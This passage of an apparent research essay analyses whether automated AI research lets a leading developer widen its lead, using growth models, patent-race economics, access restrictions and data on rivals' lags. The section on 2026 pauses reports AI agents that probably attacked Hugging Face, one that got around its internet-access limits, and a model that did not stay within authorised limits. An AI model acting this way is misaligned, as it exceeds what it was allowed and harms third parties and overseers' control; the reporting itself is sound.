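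They averaged the three subfields to get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. With these values, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, so nine doublings take about 17 months in total, which is enough to make progress more than ten times as fast.

The calculation models a single actor, but its numbers can also be applied to the two-developer illustration. At the outset, a follower four months behind on the same path would need less than twice the leader's computing power to train an equally good model. By the time the pace of progress has risen tenfold, it would need about 18 times as much as the leader.

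The estimates of $r$ are very uncertain. Their 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people publishing in a subfield, which misses anyone who contributed from a neighbouring field. Chan and colleagues also point out that computing power was growing rapidly in those years. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from that growth, in which case $r$ would be lower in an acceleration with fixed hardware. Other omissions bias the estimates downward. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

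The value of $\lambda$ is also odd. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Growth economists usually assume that $\lambda$ is at most 1, as Whitfill and Wu (2025) do in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* The size of $\lambda$ matters because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$, while $r$ is their ratio. Halving both leaves $r$ at about 1.4, but the tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months instead of 17. A follower would have more than a year longer to automate its own research.

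### Whether the feedback is already strong enough

Full automation is a hypothetical starting point. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether today's partly automated research could already sustain an acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities together, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1:

$$r \times \text{extra research effort per index point} \times \text{index points per unit of log efficiency} > 1.$$

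The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI systems. Data from past models suggest that the last quantity is about 6.5, so a 10% gain in efficiency adds roughly 0.6 points. Cunningham and colleagues take $r$ to be 1, because efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. The remaining quantity therefore has to exceed about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than that amount.

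The actual figure appears to be lower than 15% per point. In a survey published with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, engineers said that the company's AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8, and got about 9% per point. They think the engineers very probably overestimated the effect. Even if the engineers were right, a fourfold gain is well short of the more than ninefold gain that 15% per point would have produced.

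The threshold, though, is at least as uncertain as the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of efficiency growth, including one of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. Putting that figure into their formula raises $r$ to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. Research effort may also have grown faster lately than they assume, because developers now use much more computing power on AI coding, and that would raise the threshold again. The calculation is therefore better evidence that the 9% is close to the threshold than that it falls short. They expect the benefit per point to keep rising as AI improves.

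Cunningham and colleagues' $r$ of 1 and Chan and colleagues' range of 1.2 to 1.9 measure different quantities, because Cunningham and colleagues count computing power as part of research effort, while Chan and colleagues count only labour. Chan and colleagues say that counting every input should give a higher $r$, so the difference in definition does not explain why Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is lower.

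METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has some direct evidence on what a developer gains by spending more on AI researchers. It gave AI agents increasing budgets to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first but almost stopped making progress once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. This result comes from a single run on one small problem. If it holds more widely, a leader gains little by running a million copies of an AI researcher instead of a thousand, and a follower can get the easy improvements just as cheaply.

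### When experiments limit research

If a developer's computers can run only a limited number of experiments, adding researchers eventually just lengthens the queue of experiments waiting to run. Whitfill and Wu treated research labour and research computing power as separate inputs and estimated how easily one can replace the other.

Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, a developer can largely make up for scarce computing power with more or better researchers, who can, for instance, design smaller and cleverer experiments. Below 1, the scarcer input sets a limit. If the elasticity is 0.5, the two inputs count equally, and a developer starts with equal amounts of both, even an unlimited supply of researchers can only double research effort. With $\lambda$ at 1, a leader with those researchers would be at most twice as fast as a follower with the same machines. In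 the leakage example above, a twofold speed advantage led to a 1.7-fold gap.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, which let Whitfill and Wu measure how far the companies shifted towards it. Their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which implies that labour and computing power are good substitutes. On that estimate, automated researchers could keep accelerating progress without more chips.

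An alternative version of the model assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest models. Progress then depends on how many such experiments a developer can afford, and each one has become more expensive as models have grown. The estimate falls to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms don't help either, because they make experiments and full-sized models cheaper in the same proportion.

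The answer depends almost entirely on whether experiments have to grow with the models, and the data do not settle that. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small trials, but that such trials may reveal little about methods that matter only at large scale.

The data are also limited. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company, in every year, used one third as much computing power for research as for training its models. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A wrong ratio would matter only if the true ratio changed over the decade, in which case the alternative estimate could be badly wrong.

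If experiments do have to grow, a private workforce of AI researchers adds little to a lead, and what counts is who has more chips. Algorithms may depend on chips in another way too. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones, at about 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold. They also describe an extreme case, in which capability $C$ depends on algorithms $A$ and training compute $T$ like this:

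$$C = \min(A, T) \times T.$$

Once $A$ is larger than $T$, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more computing power. A follower with the same machines would catch up as soon as its own $A$ reached $T$, however far the leader's algorithms had advanced. The real relationship is surely less extreme. Developers may also have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning large runs, and automated researchers with fixed machines could look for a different kind.

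Parts of the work that AI cannot speed up limit a lead in the same way. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if the leader gets so far ahead on that stage that it needs almost no computing power, the other stage still needs as much as before, so training becomes only about twice as efficient overall. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, with rapid progress on whatever is easy to check automatically, followed by a slowdown when the rest becomes the bottleneck.

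### How large and how long an acceleration could be

Forethought concludes that the first AI systems able to automate all AI research might create far more advanced systems within months, even with fixed computing power. It acknowledges that each new model could take months to train, but better algorithms would shorten training runs and reduce the computing power experiments need, so progress might keep accelerating.

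The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord is more doubtful about how far this can go. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he argues that the usual equation leaves out what he calls the generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to produce the next one. The equation treats efficiency as rising smoothly, as if every improvement sped up research immediately. In practice, a developer has to design, train and test a new system before using it.

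Ord proves that efficiency can grow towards infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, however large the improvement in each generation. Some loops in AI development are already very short. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the model itself stayed the same. Improving a model's initial training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord thinks each kind of loop probably has a minimum length.

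This objection applies to the earlier illustration, in which the leader's efficiency doubles every nine days after 1.75 years. Training a leading model can currently take three months or more, so unless training took much less time, each new model would have to be about a thousand times as efficient as the last. The 33-fold gap therefore requires faster training as well as a high $r$.

Ord finds it plausible that an acceleration would go through several phases. Progress would start at the pace of human research, then speed up as automation shortens the generation time. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, efficiency would grow at a steady but much higher rate, then level off near some limit.

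If a follower is on the same path as the leader but four months behind, the capability gap widens while the leader is speeding up. The gap holds steady at a high level once both are growing at the machine-driven rate, and closes after the leader reaches the limit. For example, if the machine-driven rate were ten times today's rate, the gap would hold at about 39-fold, then disappear within four months of the leader levelling off. It closes completely only if both developers face the same limit and the leader does not use those months to stop the follower.

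Ord does not forecast how large or long an acceleration would be. According to the published summary of a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he thinks that AI improving itself will probably not set off an intelligence explosion. But he sees a larger gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind as one of the dangers, because it would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that small differences in skill between companies could become large differences in capability. Both warnings are consistent with the arithmetic of a constant lag, but neither comes from a model that includes rivals.

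A large gap in efficiency may also look small on another measure. In Ord's example, the average time a system works before making a mistake could rise without limit, while its share of correct answers only approaches 100%. If a follower's system fails once in 100 tasks and the leader's fails once in 3,300, the leader is 33 times better by the first measure and about one percentage point better by the second. The difference hardly matters to a company choosing a writing assistant, but it could matter a great deal to someone running a chain of a thousand steps in which any mistake ruins the result.

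### Several developers at once

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models several developers together, with spillovers between them. For each developer, he divides how much a small improvement adds to its later research by how much harder that research has become. Small gains build on themselves if this ratio is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. He uses similar ratios for the effect of each developer's improvements on the others.

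His main result is that the whole field can accelerate even when no developer could do so alone. An advance at one developer improves another's research, and some of the benefit later returns to the first. The combined effect can therefore be above 1 even when all the individual ratios are below 1.

In an invented example with two identical developers and no delays, each developer's own improvements have a ratio of 0.7 and those it receives from its rival have a ratio of 0.4. The ratios add up to 1.1, which is above 1, so both developers accelerate. In Burtsev's equations, the gap between them depends on the difference between the ratios. That is 0.3, which is below 1, so any lead fades. With ratios of 1.3 and 0.1, both developers still accelerate, but the difference is 1.2, so a lead grows.

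The gap between two developers widens only if each one's own improvements help it much more than its rival's do. Faster progress across the field therefore doesn't prove that the leader's advantage is growing.

A leader in the first situation could try to protect itself by keeping its advances secret while still learning from the follower. The follower's ratio for received improvements would fall from 0.4 to zero, and the leader would soon have less to learn from it. Each developer would be left with its own ratio of 0.7, and the acceleration would die out for both. This is a numerical version of Hanson's objection to the closed project, and it holds only while the leader's own ratio is below 1.

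## How rivals and the leader respond to a lead

The calculations so far assume that the follower keeps researching however far behind it falls, and that the leader never pauses or changes what it sells. In practice, a follower might abandon an expensive race it expects to lose, and a leader might slow down or withhold its best model. Economists have modelled such choices since the early 1980s, mostly for firms racing to a patent.

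### When a small head start ends the race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when a firm with a tiny head start can drive out its rival. In its first model, two firms look for the same invention. Each spends money at a fixed rate while it does research, and its chance of success at any moment rises with the time it has already spent. The patent is valuable enough to make research profitable for one firm, but not for both if neither gives up. The firm that starts first, even by a day, therefore does all the research, and the other drops out immediately.

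Both firms would lose money early on, because success is still unlikely. If both carried on, the firm that started first would also be first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. After that it would never quit, and the follower, still facing a loss, would have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower gives up early to save its money. It does so even though it might have found the invention first by luck, because it can never become the more likely winner.

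Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar result for two players who take turns to pay for progress towards a finishing line. A player who is far enough ahead proceeds as if it had no rival. If the two start close together, whoever moves first spends enough to get that far ahead, and competition makes no difference after that. But a player who starts further back can still win if it values the prize much more, is more patient, or makes progress more cheaply.

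These results challenge competitive smoothing, because they imply that a rival with nearly the same abilities may put no pressure on the leader. But they depend on a single prize that cannot pay for two competitors. AI does not look like that at present, because several developers sell models at the same time, and a developer can earn money from a model that is not the best. A follower with paying customers has a reason to continue even if it never expects to lead.

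Automated research could make the assumption more realistic. If developers believed that the first to automate would take most of the market or gain a decisive strategic advantage, second place would be worth much less. Investors might then refuse to fund a developer that was behind, particularly if the cost of staying in the race kept rising. A government that cared mainly about not losing might fund it anyway, like the player Harris and Vickers describe who values the prize more.

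### Why a follower might stay in

A follower has a reason to continue if it might overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues show one way this can happen by splitting research into two stages, a preliminary invention and then a patentable design. A less experienced firm may get lucky and finish the first stage before its rival. It is then ahead, and the former leader may quit.

Secrecy can help a follower catch up. In one model, each firm learns what its rival has done only after a delay. In each period, a firm can take one step at low cost or two steps at more than twice that cost. A follower two or more steps behind gives up, but a follower one step behind may catch up before the leader notices.

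Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the patent is worth $70 million, one step costs $4 million and two steps cost $10 million. The leader has three steps left and the follower has four. If the follower takes two steps while the leader takes one, they are level with two steps left. Each then has an even chance of the $70 million and has to pay for one more sprint, so the position is worth

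$$\frac{70}{2} - 10 = 25 \text{ million dollars}.$$

Catching up costs the follower $10 million, which it just recovers on average if the leader goes slowly 40% of the time. In equilibrium, the leader does this and sprints the other 60%. The follower gives up about 94% of the time, but competition still makes the leader work harder than a monopolist would. Halving the delay before each firm sees the other's work also halves the largest gap at which a follower will still compete, and with no delay, any lead ends the race.

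In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found a less extreme pattern when progress depends partly on chance. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. In their model, a large lead tends to grow because the follower reduces its effort more than the leader does.

Automation could make leapfrogging easier or harder. A developer that runs a huge number of experiments at once depends less on luck than a small team, so a follower would have less chance of beating it to the next important idea. But copies of one model may all overlook the same idea, and a follower with different researchers might find it. Internal deployment also makes progress harder to see. A follower can catch up unnoticed, and followers may stay in a race that they would leave if they knew how far behind they were.

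### A race with no finishing line

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) is closer to the situation of AI developers, who compete for one generation of products after another. Each industry in its model has two firms that keep innovating indefinitely. A follower must draw level before it can take the lead, but a single success closes the whole gap, however large.

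A firm's research effort depends on how much an innovation would raise its profit. A firm that already takes most of the industry's profit gains little by moving further ahead. Two level firms force each other's prices down, so each has a strong reason to get ahead. Effort is therefore usually greatest when the firms are level. In the extreme case where each innovation is very large, the leader does no research until the follower catches up.

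The table below shows how copying affects a lead in the model, using the formulas for very large innovations and invented numbers. In this example, price competition is fierce, the interest rate is 5%, and two level firms would each make an advance about once a year without copying.

| Extra catch-ups per year from copying | Share of time the firms are level | Advances at the frontier per decade |
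|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 17% | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 4.2 |
| 2 | 81% | 3.8 |
| 5 | 96% | 1.9 |

Some copying speeds up progress because it brings the firms level more often, and firms work hardest when they are level. When copying becomes very easy, the firms are almost always level, but neither gains much from an advance that the other will soon have.

This is a good argument for competitive smoothing, since the leader relaxes and the follower does not. But it assumes that the next innovation costs the leader as much as it would cost anyone else. Automated research breaks that assumption. If a better model also makes research cheaper, the leader gains from another advance even when it already has nearly all the customers, because that advance helps it make the next one. The assumption that a follower can close any gap with one success also seems too optimistic for a developer that lacks several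 generations of training methods.

### Buying the leader's researchers

A follower may not have to match the leader's research if it can buy the result. Suppose a developer uses its sixth model to help build its seventh, and its seventh to help build its eighth, spending $5 billion on research for each new model. If the developer sells access to the eighth model, a follower can use it to build a ninth. The leader has spent $10 billion on research to reach the eighth model, while the follower has paid only for access. If the follower finishes the ninth model first, it takes the lead.

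A follower that buys access to the leader's model gets AI researchers as good as the leader's, which is a serious objection to the idea that self-improvement guarantees a lasting lead. But the follower doesn't get the model's weights, the code that trained it or the records of failed experiments. Its own methods may still be those of the sixth generation, and it may have to spend months using the model to rediscover what the leader has learned since.

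In the equation for a follower that learns from a leader, buying access raises the follower's own rate of progress, $g_F$, towards the leader's, $g_L$. If the two rates become equal, any spillovers gradually close the gap, but without spillovers it stays the same. To overtake, the follower also needs some other advantage, such as more computing power, a better idea or a stolen copy of the model. It also needs to afford as many copies as the leader runs, at a price the leader sets.

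A leader has several ways to prevent this. The simplest is to keep its best model for internal use and sell access to the previous one. For example, a follower would pay to use the leader's seventh model while the leader uses its eighth.

A leader could also sell a version that is weaker at AI research, or sell products built with the model instead of the model itself. A drug company could buy a list of promising molecules without getting access to the system that proposed them. This is harder with software, because customers pay for models that can write, test and debug large programs. AI research uses the same skills, so removing them would remove much of what customers pay for.

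Rationing is more selective. To replace a large research staff, a rival would have to run an enormous number of copies of the model for long periods, while most customers use far less. A limit on each customer's use could therefore stop a rival from renting a whole workforce, although it would also turn away large software companies. A rival could get round the limit by saving its rationed access for the hardest problems and using its own models for the rest.

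### What the contracts forbid

The leader can also sell its best model and forbid customers to use it for competing research. OpenAI's services agreement bars business customers from using the model's output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", unless a "Permitted Exception" applies. OpenAI's *Business Terms* contain a similar ban, also with an exception, and prohibit attempts to extract or steal a model. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid individual users to develop competing models with output or to collect output automatically.

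Read literally, these terms cover much more than distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Code is also output, so a follower's engineers would seem to break the ban if they asked an OpenAI model to write part of a training program for a rival product, even if no text from the model entered the training data.

That reading would be difficult to enforce. A seller may notice a follower distilling its model, because distillation typically requires collecting a great many answers. But an engineer who asks for help with a slow program looks like any other customer, and much of the code that trains AI models resembles code for other purposes. The seller might learn that a rival was using its model only if the rival bought access under its own name or an employee talked.

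A contract also binds only those who agree to it. A follower could hire a contractor to do the work, or operate from a country where the leader would struggle to sue. Even a successful lawsuit could take years, and the follower would have trained several more models by then. In both its consumer and business terms, OpenAI acknowledges that the law may override its ban on reverse engineering.

The ban may still have some effect. Large companies with lawyers and investors may not want to base a product on a breach of contract, and a seller can stop selling to a customer it suspects. But a determined follower could do a lot of research before anyone stopped it. Keeping the model inside the company protects the lead much better than selling it under a ban.

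### What the leader gives up by keeping its best model

A leader that keeps its best model to itself gives up revenue that it needs to pay for more machines. But selling access to the model uses existing machines that could otherwise run AI researchers.

The earlier leakage example gives a rough idea of what secrecy might be worth. A leader whose research was twice as fast as the follower's settled at about 1.7 times the follower's efficiency. Suppose the whole speed advantage comes from a model the leader keeps to itself. If the leader spends $5 billion on a training run, the follower would need about $8.5 billion to get the same result, so secrecy costs the follower an extra $3.5 billion per run. A leader might reasonably give up that advantage for a year of large profits from selling the model.

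If the leader's research were ten times as fast, the gap in the same example would be 116-fold, and matching the leader's training run would cost the follower $580 billion. The leader would need an extraordinary offer to give up that advantage. The more a model speeds up research, the stronger the case for keeping it in-house, so a developer might sell its best models for years and then stop just as they became most useful to rivals.

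Competition discourages a leader from withholding its best model when a follower has one about as good, because the leader would lose customers to the follower and gain little from secrecy. But a leader two generations ahead can sell its second-best model and still offer the best product on the market. A larger lead therefore reduces the sales a leader loses by keeping its best model secret, and secrecy helps the lead grow.

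If the leader withheld its best model, the follower's customers and investors would see only the leader's second-best. They might keep funding the follower because the gap looked small. That would help keep the leader's market competitive, but the leader's advantage in research could still grow.

### When both firms fear a disaster

In the models so far, a leader's only reason to hold back is profit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, adds the risk that developing too fast causes a disaster that permanently ends every firm's profits. In its model, two firms each choose a speed of development between zero (a pause) and one (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and in society's preparations, advances at a constant speed $v$ between zero and one. A disaster is possible whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold.

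A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ as its own capability rises and falls at a smaller rate $\beta$ as its rival's rises. Let $\lambda$ be the risk of disaster per unit of time above the threshold. (If the risk grows with distance above it, $\lambda$ is the constant risk that would make racing equally valuable.) The outcome depends on two cut-offs:

$$(1-v)(\alpha-\beta) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-v)\alpha.$$

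When the risk is below the lower cut-off, firms race because the profit from the extra progress, which they gain at rate $1-v$, outweighs the danger even if the rival races too. When the risk is above the upper cut-off, a firm would rather slow down for a while than race continuously, even if its rival never slows.

Between the cut-offs, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In one of the paper's examples, $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is 1 and $v$ is one half, so the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. From a level start at the threshold, each firm's expected profits are worth about 0.40 if both keep pace with safety, about 16% more than the 0.345 they are worth if both race. But a firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, slightly less than if it had raced. It therefore races if it expects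 its rival to race, although both firms would prefer to slow down together.

In the restrained equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up. The leader may race a little further first, but then slows or pauses, and the two firms continue side by side at the speed of safety progress. The leader gives up its lead because ending the race is worth more to it than staying ahead. If safety is too far behind, however, waiting takes too long, and the leader keeps racing.

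Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all make restraint easier to sustain. The threat of a renewed race can also help. Each firm can keep to the safe pace as long as the other does, and start racing if the other exceeds it.

That threat works poorly if neither firm can see what the other is doing. With a delay of $L$ before new capability becomes visible, a firm that secretly starts racing while its rival keeps to the safe pace builds a lead of

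$$(1-v)L$$

before the rival can respond. If the rival then races at the same top speed, the gap stays at that size. In the example above, with a constant risk of 0.9, restraint survives only if the delay is shorter than about 0.6 of the model's time units. Those units do not correspond to months, but the direction is clear. A longer delay makes cheating more profitable, unless the risk is above the upper cut-off.

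In the model of the AI race, a delay in observing a rival's moves lets either firm break away, because the other cannot respond to a move it has not seen. In the 1983 patent-race model, such a delay let a follower catch up unnoticed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

Automated research would probably make secret racing more tempting than *Cooperating against Catastrophe* implies. In the paper's model, hidden capability never speeds up further research. But a developer with automated researchers could use them during the delay to speed up its work. Its lead would be larger than $(1-v)L$ and might keep growing after the rival began to race.

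### The pauses of 2026

Developers have recently shown some willingness to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* recounts that in September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to limit the pace of frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of other American AI companies, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, voiced support. Critics warned that government action to limit the pace might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

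Some of the slowing had already begun. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after finding that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company held back its largest planned training run of this type until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

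OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around the limits on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

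Pausing the use of models affects the size of a lead more than delaying their release. A developer that only delays a release can still use the model for research, which may even lengthen the developer's lead. Automated researchers need tools to write code and run experiments, so a developer that stops its best models from using tools also temporarily gives up its best automated researchers.

These pauses show that a leader may slow down without a law or treaty requiring it. They are weaker evidence that developers would restrain one another as Fudenberg and Koh describe, because each company was mainly responding to failures of its own systems. Each company would also have faced legal and commercial trouble if the failures had continued.

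The pauses also did fairly little to help rivals catch up. If efficiency triples each year, rivals gain about 4% on a developer that stops all progress for two weeks. If progress were ten times as fast, they would gain about 53%. A leader would find it hardest to pause during a rapid acceleration, when a pause might matter most for safety.

Anthropic moved ahead of OpenAI in publicly available models during September. An index of test scores compiled by the research company Artificial Analysis had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 level at 53 points on 7 September. By the end of the month, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The pauses may have had little to do with this, since Anthropic had paused some of its own work and had probably been developing the new model for months. The index covers only models that outsiders can test, so it does not show whether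 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI's unreleased systems.

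## How long rivals have taken to catch up

The earlier growth calculations mostly assumed that the follower was four months behind the leader. Recorded lags for real followers range from a few weeks to several years, partly because the records measure different things. Some measure the time until a rival heard about the leader's project, and others the time until it copied the product or matched it on a test. These events can happen years apart.

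### Leaks and imitation in other industries

*How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Mansfield, 1985) reports data from 100 American firms on how soon rivals learned about their work. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail what a new product was and how it worked within about a year. A firm can report only the leaks it knows about, so the true times may have been shorter.

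Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, studied 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long. Rivals copied about 60% of the patented products within four years. But in about one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much as developing the original, usually because the innovator had practical know-how that its patents did not disclose.

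A follower that takes 70% as long as the leader to produce each generation can keep up forever without overtaking. If the leader releases a new generation every year and the follower starts copying each one the day it goes on sale, the follower catches up after about eight and a half months, stays level for the next three and a half, and then falls behind again.

Building on another firm's work takes longer than hearing about it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures the delay before one firm's research is cited by another. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Those figures include the time the second firm needed to do and publish its own research, so they are consistent with Mansfield's finding that news reaches rivals within about a year.

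### Google's private tools

Google once had a productivity tool that its competitors lacked, as a company might if it kept an AI researcher to itself. In early 2003 Google's engineers wrote MapReduce, a system that splits a huge computation across thousands of ordinary computers and recovers automatically when some of them fail. It let programmers who knew little about distributed computing process much of the web with a short piece of code. By September 2004 Google's programmers had written almost 900 programs with it.

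Google described its file system in 2003 and MapReduce, which ran on top of it, in a paper in December 2004. The programmers Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella, who were building a free search engine, had their own working version of MapReduce in 2005. It became Hadoop, which anyone could use. Yahoo, then Google's main American rival in search, hired Cutting and put a team on the project. In February 2008 Yahoo announced that it was using Hadoop on more than 10,000 processor cores to build its search index.

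A rival had a working copy less than a year after Google's paper, but Yahoo didn't use the copy on a large scale until five years after Google's first version. The copy was also slower at first. In 2008 Yahoo sorted a terabyte of data in 209 seconds on 910 machines, and a few months later Google did it in 68 seconds on 1,000. Yahoo got down to 62 seconds in 2009, with more machines. By 2010, however, Google had moved its search index to a newer system that updated it continuously instead of rebuilding it in batches.

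The MapReduce case fits competitive smoothing in one respect, since a private tool became free to everyone. But Google chose to publish, and nobody knows how long rivals would have taken if it hadn't. MapReduce made Google's engineers more productive at many things, but it didn't improve itself, and people still had to design its successor.

### Changes of lead among AI models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has counted how often a new model took first place on its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024 and was the first of 17 new leaders up to June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

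A developer can keep the lead for much longer than the median of seven weeks for a single model, though. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands" 17 times, but it often passed from one OpenAI model to another. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then its o1 led for 98, so OpenAI was in front for more than six months before Google overtook it in March 2025. OpenAI regained the lead with o3 that April and kept it through three further models until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, about seven months later. Both leads lasted roughly four times as long as the single-model median.

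Rivals were catching up during those months, though they did not take the lead. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 twelve weeks after o3, and it matched o3's index score of 147.1. By then OpenAI had released o3-pro. xAI may have needed more hardware to catch up that quickly. Epoch's estimates, which it labels speculative, give Grok 4 more than seven times the training compute of GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month after Grok 4, and it scored about three points higher.

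Many of the changes of lead were also very small. In the June 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, but each score is uncertain by several points. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of lead, and notes that several leads would have lasted longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. Scores also shift as new test results are added. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex in the late May data but behind it in the June data, so whether Google led at all in February 2026 depends on which data is used.

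Frequent changes of lead are good evidence that the best-funded developers were close together, but weaker evidence that any developer could catch up, because nearly all of the leaders were OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

### Followers that publish their models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a wider view of the field. Most of the best ones come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, while the leading American companies mostly keep their models closed.

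For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. This criterion was lenient toward the open model. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises to six months.

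The average gap in capability was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI separately estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress. Six or seven months is therefore probably a better estimate of how long an open model takes to match the frontier fully, and four months is probably a better estimate of how long it takes to stop being clearly worse.

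The choice of tests affects the measured lag about as much as the statistics do. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models in June 2026 on the index from Artificial Analysis, where Z.ai's new GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 is 3.5 points below GPT-5.4 but scores higher than any model released before Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, which makes its lag about seven months.

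The table collects these estimates with several others.

| Followers and leaders | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---:|
| Open-weight and closed models, Epoch's index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, Epoch's index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Chinese and American models, Epoch's index | From 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
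| Open-weight and closed models, furniture-assembly test | 2026 | About 7 months |
| Two Chinese open-weight models and the frontier, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

The Chinese figure comes from Epoch AI, which counts two models as level if their scores are within a point of each other. The longest lag was the 14 months Chinese developers took to pass GPT-4. In the furniture test, described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a model has to reason about photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag on it was a large handicap. The cyber estimate is from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

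Most of these figures probably understate how far behind the followers are. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. A model can also match another's scores and still be less useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. That is surely an exaggeration, but they contrast R1 with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, released in summer 2026, which they consider capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

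### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

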